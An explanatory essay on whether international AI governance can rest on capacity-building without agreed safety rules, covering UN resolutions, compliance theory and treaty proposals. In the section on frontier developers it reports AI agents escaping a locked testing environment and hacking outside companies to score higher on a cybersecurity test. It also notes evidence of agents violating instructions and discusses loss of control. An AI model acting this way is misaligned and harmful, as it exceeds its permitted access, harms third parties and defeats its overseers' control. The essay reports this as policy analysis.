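# Can international AI governance work without agreed safety rules? Capacity-building as a foundation for global cooperation

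## What is being agreed, and what is not

International AI governance is the body of agreements, institutions and technical standards through which states try to steer artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. It grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and most of it consists of non-binding declarations, principles and resolutions. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, lists 29 documents from the UN and related organisations that deal specifically with AI, none of them binding.

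Governments negotiate over both capacity-building and shared safety rules. Capacity-building is help that lets a country use, develop or govern AI. Shared safety rules are commitments by several states on what AI developers must or must not do to limit serious harm. Capacity-building has proved much easier to agree on. The main dispute is whether a global system can rest on such help while states still disagree about which AI risks matter and how much risk is too much.

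### Kinds of capacity-building

There are at least five kinds of capacity-building, and a country can get one without the others. The most familiar kind is building skills. The UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) distinguishes between the expertise to design new models, the expertise to adapt existing ones, and the ability to apply AI tools at work. Many countries start far behind. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access, and that many of the top universities with AI degrees are in the United States and the United Kingdom.

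Computing power is even scarcer. When the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI reported, developing countries hosted none of the 100 most powerful computing clusters that can train large AI models. The United States and China hold roughly 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to UN scientific panel figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). These are the leading AI states, where companies build most frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). Nobody at the UN proposes to close that gap. The Advisory Body called it unrealistic to promise computing power that even the richest countries struggle to acquire, and spoke instead of ensuring a minimum level of access.

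A third kind of help is models and data. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, and commercial models require paid licences, so the Secretary-General favours open and shared models that local developers can adapt. Many of these are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This kind of help also includes data sets in neglected languages.

The Advisory Body estimated that all of this would cost $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind. In February 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for considerably more, according to the headline of Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits* (2026).

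Help and safety overlap in the last kind, oversight capacity, which is the ability to test AI systems, set rules for what a government buys, and detect and handle incidents. A ministry that can test a model can also hold its supplier to a rule, whoever wrote the rule. But aid does not automatically include oversight capacity. The UN Secretary-General describes a "minimum irreducible capacity" that the least-equipped countries need before they can start experimenting with AI: computing, data, skills and the ability to reuse trained models. The list does not include testing a system or investigating an accident. Governance appears separately, under national strategies, which 59% of UN member states and 84% of the least developed countries did not have in 2024.

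### The ladder of safety agreement

"Agreeing on AI safety" can mean anything from using the same word, such as "safe", to admitting inspectors. We can divide agreement into five levels, from weakest to strongest, and illustrate each with the same danger, an AI model that could help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen.

1. Common principles. States agree on what AI should be like in general, for instance safe, transparent and respectful of human rights.
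2. A common list of risks. They agree on which harms they want to prevent, so that help with making pathogens is on everyone's list.
3. Thresholds. They fix the level of capability, computing power or danger at which a duty or a prohibition begins. Here that could be a certain score on a test of laboratory know-how.
4. Duties. They agree on what the developer of a model above that level must do: test it before release, report the result, guard the parameters against theft, perhaps withhold the model.
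5. Verification. Somebody other than the developer can check, by inspection or technical means, that the developer kept the commitment.

The order runs roughly from least to most demanding for a state. States do not have to agree on the items in sequence, and they sometimes write a duty without a threshold, which leaves each government to decide when the duty applies. Agreement on the less demanding items is also weak evidence that states will agree on the more demanding ones. Two governments can both endorse "safe" AI while one is thinking of pathogens and the other of false news.

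Common risk thresholds, verification and enforcement remain largely at the stage of proposals. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, mentions proposals to standardise thresholds for classifying systems, but describes approaches to risk classification as uneven. In 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI reported the results of a wide consultation that covered verification and enforcement. Respondents thought that states would first need treaty obligations, since otherwise there would be nothing to verify, and that nobody had yet made the case for institutions to do this work. They added that this assessment might change if the risks became more acute.

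### Three texts that carry both aims

Capacity-building and safety are not the property of rival documents. The UN's three main AI texts of 2024 contain both, in different proportions.

The United States led the first, resolution 78/265, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The Assembly adopted the non-binding resolution without a vote on 21 March 2024. China and 122 other countries co-sponsored it, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). Its title puts opportunity before safety, and so do its operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly resolves to bridge the AI divide between and within countries. In the fourth, it calls on member states to help developing countries with training, connectivity, finance, data, computing resources and the ability to regulate and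 procure. Technology transfer is to happen "on mutually agreed terms", so no owner of technology has to transfer it.

On safety, the resolution clearly reaches the first rung, defining "safe, secure and trustworthy" by qualities such as reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive and privacy-preserving. It partly reaches the second, because its preamble lists harms that badly designed or malicious AI could cause: wider digital divides, entrenched bias, discrimination, damage to the integrity of information, violations of human rights, accidents, and "compound threats from malicious actors". The list is unranked, mostly concerns fairness and rights, and omits loss of human control over AI systems. The complaint that the UN says too little about danger does not come only from rich countries. In *UNGA adopts first resolution on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Viviana Munoz Tellez of the South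 Centre, an intergovernmental policy organisation of developing countries, judged that the resolution recognised some of the risks, "though not sufficiently".

The text uses the language of safety rules without setting a common standard. The Assembly calls on states to refrain from using, or to stop using, AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. This is worded like a duty with a threshold, but each state decides for itself which risks are "undue". The paragraph on testing before deployment, incident reporting and safeguards is weaker still, because it only "encourages" states to act, "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities. In UN drafting, "encourages" is weaker than "calls upon", the verb the Assembly used for help to developing countries.

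China led the second resolution, 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024). The Assembly adopted it on 1 July 2024 with American support (Fortune, 2024). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters that the two resolutions were complementary, according to Morning Sun's *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The operative part is nearly all about help. It encourages states to expand technical assistance, personnel training, policy exchanges, joint research laboratories and capacity-building centres, and asks the Secretary-General to report, within existing resources, on the particular difficulties of developing countries.

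The Chinese-led resolution acknowledges that AI carries risks but says little about what they are. The preambles of both resolutions refer to "improper or malicious" design and use of AI "without adequate safeguards". The American-led resolution, 78/265, follows this with a list of harms, while the Chinese-led one says only that such use "could pose potential risks and challenges". Elsewhere, the Chinese-led resolution mentions algorithmic bias and notes that open-source software and open models carry potential risks as well as benefits. It also reaffirms resolution 78/265, so the Assembly did not disown the earlier list.

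The third text is the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* of September 2024. Governments attached it to the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration on international cooperation. Its fifth objective, on AI, includes both aims. Governments say they will help countries "access, develop, use and govern" AI systems, and will promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight". The word "govern" makes oversight capacity part of that help. Governments also asked the Secretary-General to draw up options for voluntary funding.

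The Compact is on the first rung and sets out a procedure for reaching the second. Its AI section lists no risks apart from effects on jobs and the environment. Governments committed to creating a scientific panel to assess risks, opportunities and impacts, and a Global Dialogue in which they would discuss governance. They left safety standards to the organisations that develop technical standards, and called on those organisations to collaborate. The Compact uses the firmest verb of the three texts, "commit", but the commitment is to set up the two bodies, and it doesn't require developers to do anything differently.

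None of the three contains a usable threshold or any means of verification. All three also exclude military AI, one of the more dangerous uses. The promises of help are no more enforceable than the language on safety, so a government can ignore resolution 78/311 without breaking any rule.

### Why representation became an issue

Capacity-building rose up the agenda partly because so many countries had taken no part in writing the early texts. In 2024 the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN and found that seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) were party to all of them, while 118 were party to none. The initiatives were the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, and those of the G20 (both 2019); a 2022 declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership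 on AI; the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention; a 2023 statement by G7 ministers; and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024.

The first of those numbers partly reflects which initiatives were counted. The seven countries are the G7, and one of the seven initiatives was a G7 statement, so no other country could have been counted in all seven. The 118 does not depend on including that statement. It includes 48 of 54 African states, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, against one of 23 in Eastern Europe and none of the 29 in the Western group. The count is out of date because it predates the UN's own AI forums, but it explains much of the politics that followed.

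One of the Advisory Body's two arguments for why the absence mattered was fairness. Subjects that some regions cared about, such as access to computing power, capacity development, discrimination against marginalised groups and AI in armed conflict, seldom made it onto the agendas of the major initiatives. UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, similarly argued that most developing countries have a large stake in AI but little influence over its direction.

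The other argument, about effectiveness, is more open to challenge. The experts wrote that if states ever draw red lines for AI, the lines will hold only if countries worldwide accept them and there is some monitoring of compliance, since developers could otherwise move to a country without them. In the same footnote, they conceded that while any given AI system gets cheaper over time, the most advanced systems, which are arguably the most important to control, get more expensive. While that lasts, few countries can host frontier development, and a rule covering only those countries would apply to most of it. The case for universal membership is stronger for older capabilities, which get cheaper and spread.

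### What it means for governance to "work"

Some of the disagreement about AI governance arises because people can mean three things when they say an arrangement "works": that states take part in it, that countries gain capacity they lacked, or that it changes dangerous conduct. Conduct changes if, for example, a company tests a model it would otherwise have released untested, or a government forbids a use it would otherwise have allowed.

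The number of countries that take part in an AI governance effort is weak evidence of whether it will change how developers behave. The UN's Global Dialogue, which held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, was the first AI forum to give all 193 member states a place. But Tanner and colleagues report that some participants in an expert discussion later that month found the Geneva talks abstract and high-level, and that the General Assembly had mandated only one further session. Nothing in their account suggests that any developer changed its behaviour because of the meeting. By contrast, a testing agreement between the United States and China alone would leave out 191 governments but could still change how companies build most of the world's frontier AI.

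There are four main positions on what to do. Those who see capacity-building as a foundation expect spillover, where cooperation on an easy subject leads states to cooperate on a harder one. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI similarly hoped that joint work on AI capacity would produce "habits of cooperation". A second group insists that safety rules must come first, because help can spread dangerous capabilities and occupy diplomats before anyone has settled what is too dangerous to build. A third favours conditionality, where countries would get computing power, models or money only if they keep a safety rule. A fourth would leave safety to national governments and small groups of states instead of global negotiations. This view draws support from the argument at Brookings that consolidating international AI governance is premature and that today's decentralised efforts suit the technology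 better.

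## The case that capacity-building can be the foundation

Most people who would start with capacity-building also want AI to be safe. Their claim is about order: help brings countries in and equips them, and shared safety rules can grow from there. No single author sets out the whole argument, but it has four premises:

1. Rules that only a few countries write lack legitimacy and leave gaps.
2. Most states will join only what serves their development.
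3. A state that cannot test or oversee AI cannot keep a safety rule.
4. Working together builds the trust and institutions that harder agreements need.

The claim about trust and institutions matters most, because the other claims alone justify helping poorer countries but give no reason to expect safety rules to follow.

### Who makes the case

China is the most powerful country to champion capacity-building. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it declared that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI and called for testing based on levels of risk. It followed this with a Global AI Governance Action Plan in 2025. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes China's work around the plan as supplying open-source models, training, digital infrastructure and industrial applications. In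 July 2026, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization and offered developing countries 5,000 training places, according to *From Shanghai to the World* (Center for International Security and Strategy, 2026), a podcast from Tsinghua University.

Yao does not think safety can wait. The report calls security risks a "bottom-line issue" and would let governments differ over development but have them draw "clear red lines" on security. Fudan published it for China's main AI conference, and it is favorable to Chinese policy, so it is better evidence of how Chinese scholars explain that policy than of what the policy has achieved.

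The South Centre, the developing countries' own policy organisation, puts development first more bluntly. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. On regulation, it wants "interoperability, not uniformity", meaning that countries would write their own rules to suit local conditions and make them compatible with one another's. It also wants developing countries to help set safety approaches and evaluation frameworks. These demands are lopsided because the South Centre wants technology transfer to be mandatory, which would bind the countries that own the technology, while every country keeps its freedom over regulation.

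Writers on India and Africa tend to be more practical. Sharma and Munga (2026), in *South-South AI Collaboration*, find that national AI strategies across the Global South converge on economic development, which in much of Africa means jobs for a young and growing population, and economic security, which means less dependence on foreign suppliers of computing power and models. Many of these governments care less about frontier AI than about tools for farming, health care, schools and public services. In a policy brief of May 2026, Aishwarya Narayanan, a lawyer in New Delhi, and Danish, of the South Centre, complain that the series of high-level AI meetings has marginalised many developing countries' priorities. They present the New Delhi summit of February 2026 as a better model.

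These authors disagree about what help should consist of. The South Centre wants compulsory technology transfer, but Yao wants to move from transfer to "capacity co-building", in which countries develop their own computing infrastructure, data governance and safety evaluation tools. The South Centre also insists on an equal voice in making policy. Two other Fudan scholars, Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, care less about "seats at the table". They would judge inclusion by whether a country can evaluate models, regulate what it buys, build data sets and get computing power. Sharma and Munga's worry about foreign suppliers applies to Chinese companies as much as to American ones.

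### Participation and its price

The South Centre regards talks on AI governance as legitimate only if developing countries have an equal voice in them. Wider membership could make the talks more legitimate without making anyone safer. On safety, the UN High-level Advisory Body worries that developers could move to a country without rules. Yao adds that companies could process users' data where privacy protection is weak, and that countries might then compete to have the loosest rules.

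Such gaps matter more for the use of existing models than for frontier development, which few countries can host, because a country can run a powerful system it could never have built. Yao mentions a Malaysian company that operates AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and open-source models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A safety rule for companies that train frontier models could work without Malaysia, but a rule about who may run such models would not cover companies there unless Malaysia took part.

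Broad participation also tends to produce a weak first agreement. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), a study of why states keep or break treaties, notes that a drive for universal membership may force negotiators to accommodate states with little money, technical skill or administrative capacity. A common solution, they write, is to start with light obligations and raise them as experience grows. The value of broad participation for safety therefore depends on whether the obligations are later raised.

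It is plausible that most states will join only what serves their development. International law binds no state without its consent, and the strategies that Sharma and Munga describe are mostly about growth and independence. But developing countries vary a lot. Cai and Guan place most African Union members in a development-first group. They describe the ASEAN countries of Southeast Asia as balancing different sets of rules, and India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as trying to shape their own. Small island states in the Pacific and the Caribbean mostly work within frameworks that regional and international bodies provide. Help with development is probably not the only thing that would persuade all of these governments to join.

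Governments that join an agreement for the help it offers may not care about the rest of it. Tallberg (2002) points out in *Paths to Compliance* that a state may value taking part and signing without valuing the rules. Cai and Guan expect developing countries to coordinate loosely on affordable computing power, open models, local-language data and AI in public services, none of which is a safety rule.

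Interests can change, though. Chayes and Chayes describe treaty-making as a process in which governments "explore, redefine, and sometimes discover their interests". A health ministry that joins a programme to get diagnostic software, then finds that the software fails on patients in its own country, might well come to want tests before release. It is less obvious how that experience would make the ministry want limits on models that could help someone make a pathogen.

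### What it takes to keep a rule

The claim that states need capacity to keep a safety rule has the most developed theory behind it, known as the managerial account of compliance. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes thought that states seldom break treaties on purpose. More often the treaty is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the required changes take time. If that is right, the remedies are clearer rules, help and patience, and punishment is mostly irrelevant. They acknowledged that nobody can verify how well states comply in general. They adopted a tendency to comply as a working assumption because it directs attention to things that negotiators can improve.

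How much capacity a state needs depends on what it has promised. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Only states carry out such tests, and any state, however poor, can refrain. A treaty to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30% requires more of a government, because the gas comes from power stations and cars. The government has to pass a law, write detailed regulations and enforce them, which takes scientists, officials and money. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully met their duty to report their annual consumption of those chemicals. The great majority of the others were developing countries, most of which could not comply without technical help.

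Most AI safety rules would resemble the sulphur treaty. Private companies build the models, so a government that promises testing before release needs people who can tell whether a test was any good. But most of the work would fall to the United States and China, which have far more expertise than the countries that capacity-building is for. Training officials elsewhere would do little for a rule on frontier development, though it would help much more with rules that every government has to apply at home, such as reporting incidents or checking the systems that ministries buy. Governments need almost no capacity to keep some promises, such as not putting AI in charge of their own nuclear weapons.

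Capacity is no guarantee, either. Chayes and Chayes mention that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme drew on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, two countries that presumably had the will and the means to control such exports.

A bigger problem with using the managerial account to defend a help-first approach is that capacity-building can't clear up an ambiguous rule. Training officials won't settle which risks are "undue" under the General Assembly resolution of March 2024. In the ozone case, governments agreed what to cut and then undertook to help poorer members pay for it. The managerial account explains how help lets states keep a rule they have already agreed, so it gives little support to the idea that help will produce the rule.

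Critics also doubt that we can learn much from good compliance. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, give the example of a school orchestra that rehearses less but may make no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier music. States may likewise comply without much enforcement because they choose treaties that require little of them. The three call a treaty deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it, and argue that deeper treaties need stronger punishment.

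They illustrate this with two governments that each charge a 100% tariff and agree to cut it. Each government gains from the treaty but would gain more in the short run by cheating. If one cheats, the other goes back to high tariffs for n periods. The treaty holds if the gain from cheating once is no larger than the loss that follows:

D − C ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)(C − N)

Here C is a government's benefit per period when both sides keep the treaty, D is its benefit in a period when it cheats, and N is its benefit when neither side cooperates. The discount factor δ, which is 0.95 in the example, measures how much a government values the next period relative to this one. As the promised cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A two-period punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about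 37%.

The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the reasoning also applies to AI. Companies and governments would have strong reasons to cheat on a rule that made developers delay or withhold a profitable model, no matter how well they could test.

Evidence from the European Union supports parts of both accounts. Tallberg found that member states broke EU rules both because they lacked legislative and administrative capacity and because they had incentives not to adjust. The EU responds to both problems. It pays for adjustment through special funds, gives new members extra time and issues guidance on unclear rules. If a state still does not comply, the European Commission can take it to the European Court of Justice, with sanctions as a last resort. Tallberg also compared the EU with regimes on trade, the environment and human rights, and concluded that help and enforcement work best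 together. This suggests that many safety regimes need capacity-building, but that it is a poor substitute for their other parts.

### From easy cooperation to hard agreements

The hope that practical cooperation will lead to harder agreements goes back to functionalism, the approach of the political thinker David Mitrany. Mitrany (1948) complained in *The Functional Approach to World Organization* that reformers would sooner fight over a theory than "pull together on a problem". He wanted states to set up international bodies for shared needs, such as transport or disease control, and give each only the powers its task required. States could then cooperate without first settling who was sovereign over what. As such bodies multiplied, countries would have more to lose from conflict.

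In *The Uniting of Europe*, the American political scientist Ernst Haas (1958) turned this into a theory of how cooperation spreads, based on his study of the European Coal and Steel Community, the forerunner of the EU. In his account, spillover depends more on self-interest than on goodwill. A common market in coal and steel works badly while each government still sets its own freight rates, so governments that want the market's benefits have a reason to cooperate on freight rates too. Meanwhile, companies, unions, political parties and officials start directing their demands to the new institutions, and some press for those institutions to do more.

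Europe was unusually well suited to this. The members of the Coal and Steel Community were neighbours with close economic ties, and they set up a common executive and a common court. Tallberg stresses that such independent institutions make the EU better at securing compliance than arrangements that governments run themselves. The UN's AI forums have nothing comparable. Even in Europe, spillover was unreliable. President Charles de Gaulle of France effectively paralysed the Community in the "empty chair" crisis of 1965–66 (Niemann and Schmitter, 2009). Haas declared the theory "obsolete" in the mid-1970s, and it recovered only when European integration picked up again a decade later.

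Defenders of Haas's theory reply that he never meant it for Europe alone. His *International Integration* (1961) asked whether methods from Luxembourg, Paris and Brussels could work in Accra, Bangkok and Cairo, or at the UN. He later studied a global body, the International Labour Organization (ILO), and found that it had developed a meaningful body of labour law. Rosamond, in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies*, argues that critics have read the theory too rigidly and that it can help explain other regions. Nakazawa (2016), in *The Significance of Classic Functionalism in the Contemporary International Society*, suggests that practical arrangements of the kind Mitrany favoured remain important for many developing countries, though wealthy countries may find his approach dull.

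John Ruggie, a student of Haas, applied these ideas while working for UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan from 1997. He used Haas's advice to separate the technical side of an issue from the struggle for power around it. Ruggie (2008) counts the Millennium Development Goals and the UN Global Compact among the results, in a new introduction to *Beyond the nation state* written with three other scholars. More than 3,500 companies and civil society organisations had joined the Compact by then.

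This reply shows that functional cooperation can work outside Europe, but not that it leads to safety rules. The Millennium Development Goals were targets for reducing poverty, and the Compact is a voluntary corporate responsibility scheme. The ILO did produce law, but Ruggie and his co-authors now regard it as something of a special case because of its unusual origins and form of governance. Sharma and Munga describe a similar limit in an earlier Indian project that linked universities and hospitals in India with African institutions for distance teaching and telemedicine. Despite delays and confusion over roles, the project transferred some technology and strengthened technical ties, but they do not credit it with any common rules.

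Governments may also not want integration to go very far. The encyclopedia entry *International Integration* (Haas, Hanreider and colleagues) defines it as a change that erodes each unit's autonomy and makes it part of something larger. The South Centre, by contrast, wants capacity-building to give countries more autonomy and more room to regulate as they choose. If it works as intended, some recipients may become less willing to accept common rules.

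Spillover seems most likely where countries cannot finish the easy task without taking on part of the harder one. A course for civil servants does not require this, but a shared computing centre does, because its members have to decide who may use it and for what. A shared testing laboratory would go further, since its staff would need to agree on what to test for and eventually on what counts as a bad result. Yao sees a similar opening in evaluation benchmarks, risk assessment frameworks and incident reporting, which could offer a "politically lower-sensitivity entry point" for cooperation.

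The ozone treaties give this narrower version some support. Chayes and Chayes describe how the Vienna Convention of 1985 required little more than cooperating on research, exchanging information and harmonising policies. Two years later, as scientists came to agree on the damage, governments well beyond Europe promised to halve their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to end it completely by the same year. But the early cooperation concerned the danger itself, so it is a much weaker precedent for broadband or farming apps than for working together on AI testing.

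Even joint testing would have to include the United States and China, the two governments that most need to trust each other on frontier AI. In capacity-building, they are mainly rival suppliers. Yao warns that a country joining one power's technological ecosystem can become locked into that power's standards, data arrangements and compliance rules. Separate American and Chinese training programmes could therefore deepen the divide between the two ecosystems, and would give neither government practice in working with the other.

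## The case that safety rules must come first

In capacity-building, the United States and China are mainly rival suppliers, but to people who want safety rules first, they matter because their companies build the AI systems most likely to cause a catastrophe. They argue that the gravest risks come from the most capable models, which are built by a few developers in a few states, so an agreement that leaves those states out can't remove the risks, however many other countries sign it.

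### A few developers in a few states

The United States and China together hold about 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports a similar concentration in AI models. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. Private companies developed 91% of notable models, so they make many of the decisions about safeguards and release.

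If the other 191 UN members all passed the same strict law on testing AI models, it would directly cover training on about a tenth of that computing power. Those governments could also keep untested models out of their markets, as the EU does with systems that break its AI Act, and companies that wanted to sell there would have to adapt. But import rules would not apply to harm a model does before anyone sells it. For example, in July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

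Some other places have leverage over frontier AI. According to the UN panel, ASML, in the Netherlands, and TSMC, in Taiwan, each have at least 80% of the world market for a step in making advanced chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could help enforce a safety rule by controlling exports. The group of necessary parties is therefore somewhat larger than two, but the additions are rich economies, which are not the countries that capacity-building programmes are for.

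### Which risks need which countries

How much the rest of the world's efforts matter depends on the risk. Global public goods benefit every country, whether or not it helped to pay for them. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts these goods by whose efforts determine the result. Some need only a single best effort, such as one country deflecting an asteroid. Others depend on the weakest link. Smallpox could spread again until every country had eliminated it, so rich countries had a selfish reason to pay for vaccination in poor ones. Limiting greenhouse gases depends on the sum of efforts, so each country's cuts help a little.

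The same AI risk can belong to more than one type. Loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, is partly a research problem that a single best effort could solve, because one laboratory could in principle find a reliable way to control highly autonomous systems and publish it. The UN panel finds that no such method exists yet. Until one does, and everyone who needs it uses it, safety depends on the least careful of the few frontier developers, which makes loss of control a weakest-link problem too. A country without a frontier developer can't cause loss of control by being careless, and training its officials does almost nothing to prevent it.

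Misuse of open-weight models also depends on the least careful company. Once one company releases such a model, anyone can train the safeguards away, and other companies' caution can't undo the release. The panel rates the developer's remaining ability to limit misuse as "almost none". Preventing a release is up to the countries whose companies can train such a model, but after it, every country where somebody might misuse the model has to defend itself. That takes police, laboratories and health services that can recognise an attack. Capacity-building is useful at that stage, but it is a poor substitute for a rule on what companies may release.

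Defence against cyberattack is closer to a sum of efforts, because each hospital or ministry that secures its computers removes a target, whatever other countries do. It also depends partly on the weakest link, since attackers can use badly secured machines in one country to attack another. The UN panel considers the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse because it has less capacity to resist and recover. Models also produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and safeguards may miss local forms of crime, such as scams on East Africa's mobile money platforms. A competent incident response team in Nairobi could reduce that harm without any agreement between the United States and China.

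So without shared safety rules, governance could do a good deal about cyberattacks but very little about loss of control. Much of the dispute over what should come first is about which danger is worse. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, regard loss of control as the default outcome if companies soon build AI that far surpasses humans, and think it would probably lead to human extinction. Someone who shares that view will see training programmes as irrelevant, while someone who worries mainly about fraud and hacking has much less reason to make other work wait for a treaty.

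### Promises that are easy to keep

Development agreements can also look more successful than they are. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned that high compliance may show only that a treaty requires little, and their warning fits the UN's AI texts well. Governments set up both bodies they had promised in the Global Digital Compact, the scientific panel in 2025 and the Global Dialogue in July 2026. They complied fully without any developer having to change anything. The Chinese-led resolution on capacity-building would be even harder to break, since a government could count a training programme it was already running.

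Promises that are easy to make can still lead to something useful. The American-led resolution of March 2024 did not include loss of control in its list of harms. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose members include scientists from both the United States and China, describes the lack of reliable methods for keeping control and the growing evidence that AI agents violate instructions. Its members do not speak for their governments, so this is agreement among scientists, and states have not yet agreed on the risk.

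Another worry is that development texts take up diplomats' time and let governments appear to be governing AI. Six months of consultations before the Geneva dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The next session is in May 2027, ten months after the first. One study cited by the UN panel found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continues, the tasks will be roughly three to six times as long by the time governments meet again. In *AI explained*, Dickinson (2026) counts more than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines worldwide and notes that hardly anyone tests whether they work.

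There is less evidence that talks on development have displaced talks on safety. In September 2026, Finland and Norway launched an appeal for testing before deployment, independent evaluation and common standards for frontier models. Barbados, a small developing country, arranged with the UN to co-host a special summit on AI safety that November. Displacement is more plausible in small foreign ministries, where the same two or three people may handle every AI negotiation.

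### What the safety-first proposals ask of states

The proposals range from a treaty that would halt frontier development to a request for better tools. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, favour a conditional treaty, under which development continues unless the danger is too great. Parties would set a threshold of computing power. Public AI safety institutes would audit any model above it during training, with access to the model's inner workings. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the government would have to ensure that development paused. Auditors would also check the developer's security and risk-management procedures, and cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used.

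Deciding what is unacceptable is the hard part. Scholefield and her co-authors admit that evaluation is an immature science, and quote the British government's testing institute as saying tests cannot certify a system as safe. Two institutes could run the same tests and reach different conclusions.

According to the paper, the United States and China would have to join the treaty for it to be effective. Developing countries have a small part in it. The paper leaves global inequality out of its scope and treats shared benefits and trade mainly as incentives to sign. It does mention a suggestion for regional institutes to support countries that can't do their own audits, which would be a form of oversight capacity.

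*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping frontier AI development, potentially for decades. The draft agreement would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computing power, require approval for somewhat smaller ones and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, but people could keep using today's AI. Because the parties would not trust one another, they would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect how their owners use them.

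This plan still needs the rest of the world. The drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Even on its strongest supporters' estimates, then, the concentration argument holds only for a limited time. The drafters propose to bring other states in by offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and by sanctioning them if necessary. But the United States and China would start as the only members of the executive council, and the states most likely to join them are those with significant power or leverage over AI development. Most developing countries would get access and obligations without much say in decisions. The drafters accept that the political will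 for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. Finke recommends a five-year limit on training, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could leave with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre took.

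This reverses the order of the ozone agreements, where governments committed to research first and restrictions later. Finke would restrict first because AI develops so much faster. If the plan is workable, states could adopt a safety rule before they agreed on how much risk is acceptable, a disagreement that seems to be preventing any rule.

Enforcement is a weak point. Finke makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that a state that broke the agreement would mainly suffer damage to its reputation. The reasoning of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom implies that this would do little to protect a treaty whose members would be giving up large economic gains. Developing countries have no separate role in Finke's paper, which assumes that NATO's members and China sign and then press others to follow.

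The proposal with the most support inside the AI industry is also the least demanding. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported on it the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories by 2 August. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, because they were concerned that competition puts a company or country that slows down alone at a disadvantage.

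The request is also a kind of capacity-building, but for leading AI states. It resembles what Barnett and Scher call an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development if governments ever decide to. People can want these tools without agreeing on when to use them, so part of the safety-first camp also proposes building capacity first and settling the rule later.

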